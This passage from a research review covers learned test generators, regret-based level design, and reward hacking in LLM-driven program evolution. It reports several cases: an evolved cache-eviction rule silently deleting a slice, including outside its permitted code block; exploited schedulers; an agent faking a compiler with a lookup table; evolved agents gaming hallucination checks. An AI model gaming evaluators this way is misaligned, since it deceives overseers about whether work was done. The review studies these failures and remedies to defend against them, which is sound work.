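For the drone, nearly all the gain came from the choice of training examples. For the car, the latent space helped even when trained on random examples, and training on difficult examples multiplied the number of failures by a further 2.4. The failures were usually about as varied as those from random search, though in one drone search they were 66% less varied.

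The best variation operator depended on the encoding. With the original road genotype, operators designed for roads, such as reversing the order of the bends, did better than general-purpose ones. In the latent spaces, the general-purpose operators did better on both tasks. This makes sense because reversing a list of curvature values gives the same bends in the opposite order, while reversing a list of latent numbers may give an unrelated road.

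Knowledge about difficult tests also seems to help more when it is built into the encoding than when it guides the search. AmbieGen, an earlier method, used the same low-compute rules to decide which candidates to simulate. Searching the latent space learned from difficult examples found 59% more failures than AmbieGen on the drone task and three times as many on the car task.

The drawback, as with Gaier and colleagues' learned encoding, is a bias towards the training examples, which the rule selected for sharp bends. Failures can have other causes. Peltomäki and colleagues show two similar-looking roads that a human driver would handle equally well, but at most 26% of the car left the lane on one and 99% on the other. A tester could keep some of the budget for the original encoding to look for failures that do not depend on sharp bends.

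Humeniuk and Khomh measured diversity by comparing the tests, not the behaviour they caused. This can be misleading for prompts, but it seems to work fairly well for roads. In *Does road diversity really matter in testing automated driving systems?*, Klikovits, Riccio and colleagues (2026) examined 53 measures of diversity on more than 97,000 roads driven by two driving agents. Sets of roads with more varied shapes led to more varied driving, with a correlation of up to 0.95. This result concerns driving behaviour in general, so failures on a varied set of roads could still come from a single fault.

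### Training levels chosen by regret

A generator that looks only for low scores will tend to produce impossible levels, which teach an agent nothing. Regret-based design looks instead for levels where the agent falls short of what is possible:

regret = best achievable score − the agent's score.

In a maze with no exit, both scores are 0, so the regret is 0. If a good agent could solve a maze for 1 point and the current agent cannot solve it, the regret is 1.

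An agent's regret on a level is the gap between the best achievable score and its own. The best achievable score is usually unknown, so PAIRED, an early method, trains a second agent and uses the difference between the two agents' scores to estimate regret. ACCEL keeps levels with high estimated regret and makes small edits to them, so they can become more complex as the agent improves. CLUTR first trains a network on random tasks, and its generator then picks points in that network's latent space instead of placing every tile.

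The genotype can include the opponent as well as the layout. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, describes MAESTRO, which chooses both a level and an opponent for two-player games. As training went on, its laser-tag levels gained walls and its racing tracks gained sharp turns. The level and the opponent that each had the highest average regret did not always form the pair with the highest regret. A search that varied only the level against one fixed opponent could therefore miss weaknesses that depend on a particular pairing.

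With MADRID, Samvelyan also used regret to test an agent that had already been trained. The method searches for starting situations in simulated football where the trained team, TiZero, does worse than a reference team would. It sorts these situations by reference team and by which of 160 zones of the pitch the ball is in. One of the weaknesses it exposed involved offside. Because MADRID compares TiZero only with the reference teams, a weakness that TiZero shares with all of them would produce no estimated regret.

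### Goal misgeneralisation

*Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when an agent acts capably in a new situation but pursues a goal that merely coincided with the intended one during training. Whether a generator can expose it depends on which environments its encoding can represent. Suppose a warehouse robot is rewarded for reaching its charger, which is always beside the door during training. A robot that has learned to go to the door will earn the same reward. If the genotype stores only the walls, the charger is beside the door in every possible level, so the search cannot reveal the flaw.

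Now suppose the genotype includes the charger's position, but random generation puts it away from the door in only one level in 1,000. If the robot trains on random levels, its mistake lowers its score by an average of 0.001 points per level, which is a very weak signal for correcting it. The regret is 1 in the rare level and zero in the others, so a regret-based generator would select the rare level repeatedly after finding it.

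A batch of 1,000 random levels has about a 37% chance of containing no such level. A search that edits earlier levels can reach one in a single step if its variation operator can move the charger, but can never reach one if the operator can only add and remove walls. Finding such a level also depends on how regret is estimated. If both of PAIRED's agents have learned to go to the door, they both fail and the estimated regret is zero, even though the true regret is 1.

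### Tasks written as code or text

In OMNI-EPIC, language models write new training environments as code and judge whether they are interesting. Code can describe almost any task, whereas a grid of tiles can hold only the objects its designer listed. But the success test is also code, and it can be wrong. For example, if the task is to carry a box across a bridge and the test checks only whether the box ends up on the far side, an agent could pass by throwing the box, without learning to carry it. If a bug in the test makes success impossible, the task will look very difficult. A path-finding program can check whether a dungeon can be completed, but there is no general way to check that code tests what its author intended.

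Maths problems make such faults easier to count, because someone can work out the correct answer. In *DÉJÀQ* (Röpke, Coward and colleagues, 2026), a language model rewrites the problems it is training on, and MAP-Elites stores them by setting, such as science or personal life. The model can change the setting, add irrelevant details or alter the mathematics. The first two changes are meant to leave the answer unchanged. After the third, the model has to work out a new answer, which then serves as the success test.

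The search scores a problem by its *learnability*,

p(1 − p),

where p is the probability that the model's answer matches the stored one. The score is highest, at 0.25, when the model succeeds half the time, and falls to zero when it always succeeds or always fails. Röpke and colleagues expected this to remove faulty problems, since a model should rarely match a wrong answer.

They tested this by evolving problems for 100 rounds with a fixed model and checking the results with a stronger model, GPT-5-mini. The table gives the share of invalid problems using the model from before or after training.

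| Changes allowed | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Setting only | 22% | 36% |
| Setting, details and mathematics | 44% | 37% |

Before training, allowing changes to the mathematics roughly doubled the share of faulty problems. Learnability worked as a filter at that stage because high-scoring problems were less likely to be invalid, but after training the highest-scoring problems were more likely to be invalid.

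Röpke and colleagues suggest that new, correct problems of the right difficulty become harder to write as the solver improves, so faulty ones take up a larger share. The score also favours faulty problems. If a trained model solves a sound problem 95% of the time, the problem scores 0.0475. A faulty problem whose stored answer the model matches half the time scores 0.25, so it would replace the sound one in the same cell. This is reward hacking by the search, because the score was meant to find useful problems.

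An ambiguous problem could keep a high score indefinitely. In one published example, a fog bank crosses a city 72 miles wide, starting at a quarter of a mile per minute and slowing "uniformly" to half that speed. The stored answer is 384 minutes, which is right if the speed falls steadily over time. If the speed instead falls steadily with distance, the crossing takes about 399 minutes. A model that alternated between these readings would match the stored answer about half the time, however good it became at mathematics.

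In a second experiment, Röpke and colleagues applied up to ten changes in a row to each of 200 problems without selecting any by score. Longer chains did not have more faults, partly because a chain ended when the model's output became unreadable. Without selection, the trained models made fewer invalid problems than the untrained one, even when they could change only the setting. The setting-only model had made more invalid problems after training when selection was used, which suggests that selecting for learnability is at least partly responsible for that increase.

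Training still helped despite the faults. On a moderately difficult set of problems, accuracy rose from 77% to 84% with either set of changes, while training on ordinary problems from the original collection reduced it to 63%. The system also regularly replaced some stored problems with clean ones from that collection. But each faulty problem still rewarded the model for reproducing a wrong or arbitrary answer, and accuracy on sound problems does not measure what else the model learned from this.

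Röpke and colleagues recommend training the model to write problems as well as solve them. Rewarding it for learnability alone could teach it to write ambiguous problems, so the training would also need an independent check on the answers. Suppose 36% of new problems are faulty, and the check rejects 80% of the faulty ones and 5% of the sound ones. About 11% of the remaining problems would still be faulty, and because these have already passed the check, searching for high scores could raise that share again.

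## Reward hacking in systems that evolve programs

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early controlled test of how an agent's options affect reward hacking in reinforcement learning. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, they trained neural networks to set the acceleration of a few of the cars on a simulated road. They rounded each acceleration to the nearest multiple of a step size ε and compared different values of ε, keeping the network size fixed. Halving ε keeps every existing action and adds new ones in between, so smaller steps give the network more behaviours to choose from.

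The extra precision of smaller steps left the cars' proxy reward roughly constant but lowered their true reward, which measures what people wanted. This is probably because a larger set of behaviours contains more bad ways to earn the same proxy reward.

Pan and colleagues also varied the size of the network, the length of training and the quality of the agent's observations. In one task, cars had to merge onto a highway, and the proxy rewarded a high average speed instead of short journeys. Small networks let the cars merge, but networks above a certain size stopped them on the ramp to keep the highway fast. Both had the same actions, so a limit on actions that looks safe with a weak optimiser may fail with a stronger one. Five of the nine flawed rewards they tried reduced the true reward.

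### How much of the program a search can edit

Program evolution uses the same loop as the robot search, with source code as the genotype and a language model as the variation operator. In each round, the system puts a stored program in a prompt with the task description and a few other good programs, and asks the model for an edit. To keep one early success from taking over everywhere, many systems divide the programs into separate populations, called islands, and only occasionally copy the best ones between them. Some newer systems replace the single request with a coding agent, which can read files, run tests and fix its own mistakes before it submits an edit.

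Systems that evolve programs vary widely in how much code they can change. FunSearch evolved single functions. Vesper, described in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026), lets an agent edit a whole repository. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a coding agent edits its own code, including its tools and the way it works through a task.

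When a search works on a larger body of code, that code can include the evaluator. Vesper's starting repository contained the evaluation code as well as the algorithm, so an agent could at least read how its work would be scored. Even a search that can change very little can exploit the evaluator. If it edits only one function, it usually has to do so through what the function returns, although the FunSearch program that tampered with memory was an exception.

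### A missing slice

A language model keeps a key-value cache, which stores a set of numbers for every token it has read. The cache takes up a lot of memory, so engineers look for rules that discard the entries the model is least likely to need. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) evolved such rules with the open-source system OpenEvolve. Each candidate rule had one function that scored the tokens and another that used the scores to choose which to keep. The evaluator measured how well a language model handled long texts with the reduced cache.

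The function that chose the tokens worked in two steps. Suppose five tokens have scores of 0.2, 0.9, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.4, and the cache has room for two. The function first reorders the token numbers so that the two with the highest scores come last, for example 3, 1, 5, 4, 2. It then takes the last two, tokens 4 and 2, using a slice written in only five characters of code.

In two of four runs, the language model deleted those five characters. The function then returned all the token numbers in a new order, and the surrounding code kept every token on the list. The rule was supposed to discard 88% of the cache but discarded nothing. The evaluator did not check the length of the list, so it gave both programs a score of 95.6, almost the same as the 95.7 that a model with its full cache scored.

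Poudel and colleagues became suspicious because the two numbers were so close. They restored the slice in both programs and tested them again.

| Islands | Programs stored | Temperature | Reported score | Score with the slice restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 400 | 0.7 | 28.9 | no exploit |
| 9 | 400 | 1.0 | 95.6 | 68.2 |
| 9 | 400 | 1.2 | 20.6 | no exploit |
| 12 | 600 | 0.9 | 95.6 | 27.0 |

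The best existing method scored 70.6 on the same test, so one of the repaired programs was about as good as existing methods and the other was much worse. The exploit had hidden the 41-point difference between them and may also have helped create it. Once a program keeps every token, its scoring function no longer affects the result, so later edits can ruin that function without penalty.

The team had used more islands and a higher temperature, which makes the language model's output more random, to help the search discover a different family of scoring rules. None of the four runs found one. The settings also did not stop the exploit, because they affect which programs the search tries but don't fix the flaw in the evaluator. If one edit in 1,000 deletes the slice, a run of 500 edits has a 39% chance of including at least one that does, regardless of how many islands the edits are spread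 across. Islands can slow the spread of an exploit, but copying the best programs between them eventually spreads it anyway. With only four runs, we cannot tell whether the settings made the exploit more or less likely.

Within each island, OpenEvolve's archive sorted programs by length and by how much their code differed from other programs. Deleting five characters barely changes either measure, so the exploit would probably land in the same cell as its non-exploiting parent and replace it. If the search had sorted programs by the share of tokens they kept, the exploit would have had its own cell, labelled 100%, and anyone looking at the archive would have noticed it.

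### A limit that the software did not enforce

Poudel and colleagues later reduced how much of the code was open to editing. They used comments in the file to mark the scoring function as the only part to edit, leaving the function that chose the tokens outside the marked block. They started three runs of 1,500 edits each, but only one finished, after about three weeks.

By edit 1,073, this run had found a program that scored 90.7 at a slightly milder level of compression, within about half a point of the team's best rule. By edit 1,264, another program had replaced it, scoring 95.6. The language model had deleted the slice again, this time from the function it was not supposed to change. OpenEvolve's default prompt did not mention the marked block, and the code that applied the edits accepted changes anywhere in the file.

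Poudel and colleagues propose a fix that adds about ten lines of code to reject edits outside the block, and a sentence to the prompt. They also made the evaluator check that the list has exactly the right length and no repeated or invalid token numbers. The length rule is looser for programs that keep or discard tokens in chunks, because the total then depends on chunk size. As described, this rule could still accept a program that keeps every chunk, so the proposed extra check for programs that keep everything seems necessary.

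Enforcing the limit would have reduced performance very little here. Replacing the team's chunk-based selection with token-by-token selection changed the result by only about 0.1 points, whereas replacing an early scoring rule with the best one added 67.2. This case favours restricting the search, because almost all the useful variation was in the part that would have stayed editable, but the team knew this only after extensive testing.

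### How exploits spread through selection

Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, checked the results of 600 program-evolution runs, with 40 runs of 200 rounds for each combination of five tasks and three search methods. The evaluators for three of the tasks accepted programs that skipped most of the work.

One task was to schedule 300 database transactions. The best evolved program scored 5.06 times as high as the best of a large set of programs written independently of each other, but it had scheduled only three transactions. Among programs that scheduled all 300, the ratio was 1.02. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates had its score. Once the exploit had the top score, the search kept choosing it as a parent.

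The search method also mattered. A method called AdaEvolve produced the fivefold score. OpenEvolve's lead on the same task fell from 1.14 to 1.02 after the check, while all 40 winners from a third method, EvoX, had scheduled every transaction. All three methods used the same language model and evaluator, but they differ in several other ways, including how they choose parents and what they put in the prompt, so the comparison does not show which difference explains EvoX's result.

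Rerunning the best programs with a completeness check caught this exploit but would have missed another. On a task about sending data cheaply across a network, programs submitted a plan together with data about the connections it used. The simulator calculated the cost from that data instead of the real network. A program that misreported the connections got the same false price on every run, and the researchers could detect it only by comparing its data with the real network.

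The check for completeness took about six tests per run instead of 200, because Oved and colleagues retested a program only when it would have beaten the best valid one so far. But they applied the check to the records of finished runs. Applying it during the search would also have freed the rounds spent improving exploits.

### Longer programs and weaker tests

*SpecBench* measures reward hacking on 30 programming tasks, from a small file parser to a complete operating system kernel. Agents can see tests that check one feature at a time. Hidden tests then combine the same features, as a real user would, without adding any requirements. The measure of reward hacking is

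gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.

Almost every agent passed nearly all the visible tests. The gap grew with the length of the reference solution, and for the worst tenth of runs it rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in lines of code. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. Length explained only about a fifth of the variation. The longer tasks were also different tasks, so the result does not show what would happen if an agent could edit more of the same program.

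Most of the gaps between visible and hidden test scores came from features that did not work together. One database handled each type of query by itself but not in combination, so it passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. An honest but limited programmer could make the same mistake. Deliberate exploits were rare. In one extreme case, an agent asked to write a compiler ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the answers in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up each program in the table and printed the stored answer. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

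Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search chose the lookup table because it selected programs by their score on the visible tests. Selecting by the hidden tests would have kept the real compiler, but later programs might then have exploited those tests too.

*SpecBench* also tested repairing the evaluator by letting agents see better tests, which combined features. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, rose by 25 points on the compiler task, and hardly changed on several others. Better tests helped when an agent could write the required code but had no reason to, and helped little when the task was too hard. The whole study cost about $39,000 in model use.

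### An agent that edits its own code

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the candidates are coding agents. In each round, the system chooses an agent from the archive, and that agent studies its own test results, decides on an improvement and edits its own code. The new agent joins the archive if it can still edit code. Agents with high scores and few children are more likely to be chosen, but any agent in the archive can be. After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks on one of the benchmarks, the share of software problems solved rose from 20% to 50%.

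The search could not change the underlying language model or the code that managed the archive and chose the parents. Zhang and colleagues also ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits and kept a record of each agent's ancestors. They report no harmful or malicious behaviour in the agents. The main gains seem to be real, because an agent evolved on one benchmark scored 28.9% on another, where the original agent scored 14.2%. Tricks that worked only on the first benchmark's tests would probably not have raised the score on the second.

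In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the system to reduce hallucination, where a language model makes things up. Some agents improved their score without solving the problem. The researchers call this objective hacking, and found that it happened more often when the agents could see the functions that checked for hallucination. An agent that can't see the checks can still stumble on an edit that gets past them, but it is harder for it to write one deliberately.

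An exploit could be particularly persistent in a system like this. An agent that learns to fool a check passes its code on to its descendants, and that code also helps write the next edit. The archive never discards a working agent, so someone would have to remove the whole line of descent to get rid of the exploit.

### Evolving plans instead of programs

The same kind of search can evolve text that isn't run as code. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) had language models write plans for earning a high score under a set of rules, such as an airline's ticket conditions. A second model converted each plan into actions from a fixed list and calculated the result. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, the system added a rule against it. In 32 of the 72 simulated settings, the researchers started from real regulations and removed amendments that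 had closed known loopholes, so they could count how many of those loopholes each method rediscovered.

Four methods were each given the same number of attempts. Reinforcement learning updated the model that wrote the plans. EvoPrompt, an evolutionary method, had a fixed model combine and rewrite earlier plans. The other two methods also used a fixed model. One asked it for new plans with the growing list of rules in the prompt, and the other asked for all the plans at once, without feedback.

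| Method | Known loopholes found, real rules | Plans that used a known loophole, real rules | Known loopholes found, invented rules | Known loopholes found, fictional worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61% | 91% | 52% | 52% |
| Evolution of plans | 53% | 79% | 52% | 59% |
| Repeated prompting | 43% | 79% | 46% | 51% |
| Independent plans | 54% | 84% | 44% | 61% |

Liu and colleagues emphasise that reinforcement learning did best on the real regulations. But it had no clear advantage on the invented rules, and in the fictional worlds it did worse than both evolution and asking for many independent plans. On the real regulations, evolution found no more loopholes than asking for independent plans did.

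A judge model also rated the evolved plans as more severe but less feasible than those from reinforcement learning. On a scale from 1 to 4, the evolved plans scored 2.9 for severity and 1.9 for feasibility, compared with 1.9 and 2.8 for reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues suspect that the evolved plans were dramatic because they relied on invented details about how institutions work. If so, someone using evolution to find weaknesses in a regulation would have to discard many impressive ideas that could never work.

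They also asked models directly for loopholes, but only to see how often the models refused. Refusals were common, but almost no model refused when asked to earn a high score. There is no count of loopholes from direct requests to compare with the figures in the table.

Adding rules one at a time did not solve the problem. New loopholes kept appearing in five settings where the process continued for 100 rounds. Later plans often reused earlier tricks in forms that the new rule's wording did not cover. Making all penalties up to 20 times larger delayed the first loophole but barely reduced the number found. Lowering the temperature to 0.3 reduced the share of loopholes found in three settings from 70% to 57%, because the model tried fewer kinds of plan. The cache experiment's length check is a stronger repair because it rejects every program that keeps the wrong number of tokens, whatever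 trick the program uses.

### Keeping exploits out of the parent pool

Vesper has a second coding agent inspect each new program after scoring. Programs that the inspector flags as exploiting the evaluator cannot become parents. Ishibashi and colleagues tested this on the problem of fitting 26 circles into a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. They ran each version twice with a budget of 40 million tokens. In some versions, agents could also search a database of earlier attempts.

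| Model | Database | Inspection | Programs per run | Flagged | Best valid score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | no | no | 452 | n/a | 2.63599 |
| Larger | no | yes | 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599 |
| Larger | yes | no | 742 | n/a | 2.63599 |
| Larger | yes | yes | 568 | 16.6% | 2.63110 |
| Smaller | no | no | 110 | n/a | 2.63586 |
| Smaller | no | yes | 101 | 0% | 2.62721 |
| Smaller | yes | no | 90 | n/a | 2.63598 |
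| Smaller | yes | yes | 87 | 0% | 2.61232 |

The larger model's best valid score was the same with and without inspection when agents had no database, and lower with inspection when they had one. These figures do not support the claim by Ishibashi and colleagues that inspection improved the larger model's results. Inspection used part of the budget, so the larger model produced about a quarter fewer programs. Each run cost about $391 with the larger model and $42 with the smaller one.

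Without inspection, the larger model's searches produced scores above ten billion. The researchers removed these afterwards by ignoring anything above 3. The evaluator could have applied a similar limit from the start, because non-overlapping circles cannot cover more than the area of the square, so the sum of their radii cannot exceed √(26/π), or about 2.88.

Surprisingly, such scores did not ruin the search. Vesper chose 70% of parents from the top fifth of each island, and an island held at most five programs, so a single exploit could become the parent of most new programs there. The problem may have been too easy for this to matter. The larger model reached the level of earlier records after about a tenth of its budget, which left little to gain from the rest. Filtering parents would probably help more on a task like transaction scheduling, where exploits took over before the search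 had made much progress.

A filter also has to be very accurate. In the version without a database, the inspector flagged 26 programs per run. If a search produces 26 exploits and an inspector has a 90% chance of catching each one, it has only about a 6% chance of catching them all, and one missed exploit with an enormous score is enough to take over an island. Liu and colleagues' trained models flagged only 37% of the loopholes when asked to judge their own plans. A separate inspector might do better, but that figure is a reason to measure its accuracy before relying on it.

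Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models exploit evaluators more often. They compared only two models, and the smaller one did all the inspecting. Still, the smaller model's runs without inspection produced no impossible scores, which supports the view that it rarely or never cheated. *SpecBench* found larger gaps with weaker models, but its measure also includes honest failures. A stronger model could be better both at writing software overall and at finding exploits.

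### Changing the operator's instructions

A designer can also change only the model's instructions, leaving the model and the editable surface as they are. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) gave coding agents short statements of values based on a psychological theory. They told "openness" agents to prefer bold changes and keep several approaches going, and "conservation" agents to take small, well-tested steps. The "enhancement" statement stressed beating the record, and the "transcendence" statement stressed the good of everyone the work affects. One control group got a statement that it had no values, and the other got irrelevant text of about the same length.

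Each group had ten runs on each of six tasks, and each run had 15 rounds of up to half an hour. The researchers scored the final programs on data the agents had not seen. A randomly chosen run with openness scored higher than a randomly chosen run with conservation about 79% of the time. Runs with no values scored between the two. On a programming-contest problem, a run cost about $31 with openness and $27 with no values.

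Openness in the instructions also led to longer, more complicated code on every task. On the two tasks where the researchers examined the algorithms closely, model reviewers rated the code harder to maintain. Someone checking for exploits would therefore have more code to read and would probably find it harder to follow.

Liang and colleagues tested agents on two versions of a task based on the puzzle game 2048. Agents could edit the whole game-playing program in the first version, but only its settings in the second, which used a fixed search engine. The gap between the best and worst groups' average scores was 1.81 standard deviations in the first version and 0.70 in the second, so the agents' instructions made less difference when there was less to edit. The same might be true of instructions that encourage or discourage cheating, but the researchers measured performance and did not count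 exploits.

All the groups also had the same rules against weakening tests or editing the benchmark, and the system restored these rules before each round. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the rules worked, but its data could be used to test the effect of the values. Agents could see their scores on practice data, and the researchers later scored the same programs on hidden data. Comparing the two scores for each set of values would show whether, for example, telling an agent to beat the record makes it more likely to exploit the practice data.

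The tasks included circle packing, scored by how close each packing came to the best known one, with a maximum of seven. A cap like this limits the reward for an exploit, whereas a Vesper program could earn ten billion points. Subtler exploits remain possible. Liang and colleagues list 2.635983 as the record for 26 circles, and Vesper's best score of 2.63599 is a few millionths higher. This may be a slightly better packing, but an evaluator that tolerates tiny overlaps between circles would produce the same result.

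### Three remedies and no direct comparison

Narrowing the editable surface, repairing the evaluator and filtering parents would each have dealt with the missing slice in a different way.

| Remedy | Effect on the missing slice | Evidence on the remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow the editable surface | the search could not delete it | the cache search broke a limit that the software did not enforce | loses any good programs outside the limit |
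| Repair the evaluator | the program would count as invalid | better tests reduced the gap on one *SpecBench* task and increased it on another | someone has to know or guess the flaw |
| Filter parents | the program could score well but have no children | Vesper's best valid score did not improve | about a quarter fewer programs with the larger model |

None of these studies compares all three remedies on one task. Poudel and colleagues tried to narrow the editable surface and later repaired the evaluator, but they tested the repair on existing programs and did not rerun the searches to count new exploits. Ishibashi and colleagues varied only the filter. In red-teaming, Gautam and colleagues compared three editable surfaces, but the search could not edit the judges in any of them.

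The remedies may also work better together. If a flaw in the evaluator isn't repaired, the search can keep finding the same exploit, and the filter has to catch it every time. Repairing the flaw prevents this, but the evaluator will still reward exploits of unknown flaws unless a filter catches them. An enforced limit on editing reduces the number of flaws a program can reach, but in the cache search a single function was enough to exploit one.

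The circle-packing task would suit a direct comparison, because the larger model produced exploits often enough to count. The experiment could vary whether agents edit the whole repository or only the packing function, with or without a stricter evaluator, and with or without inspection. Ten runs of each of the eight combinations would cost about $31,000 at Vesper's prices, which is less than *SpecBench* cost.
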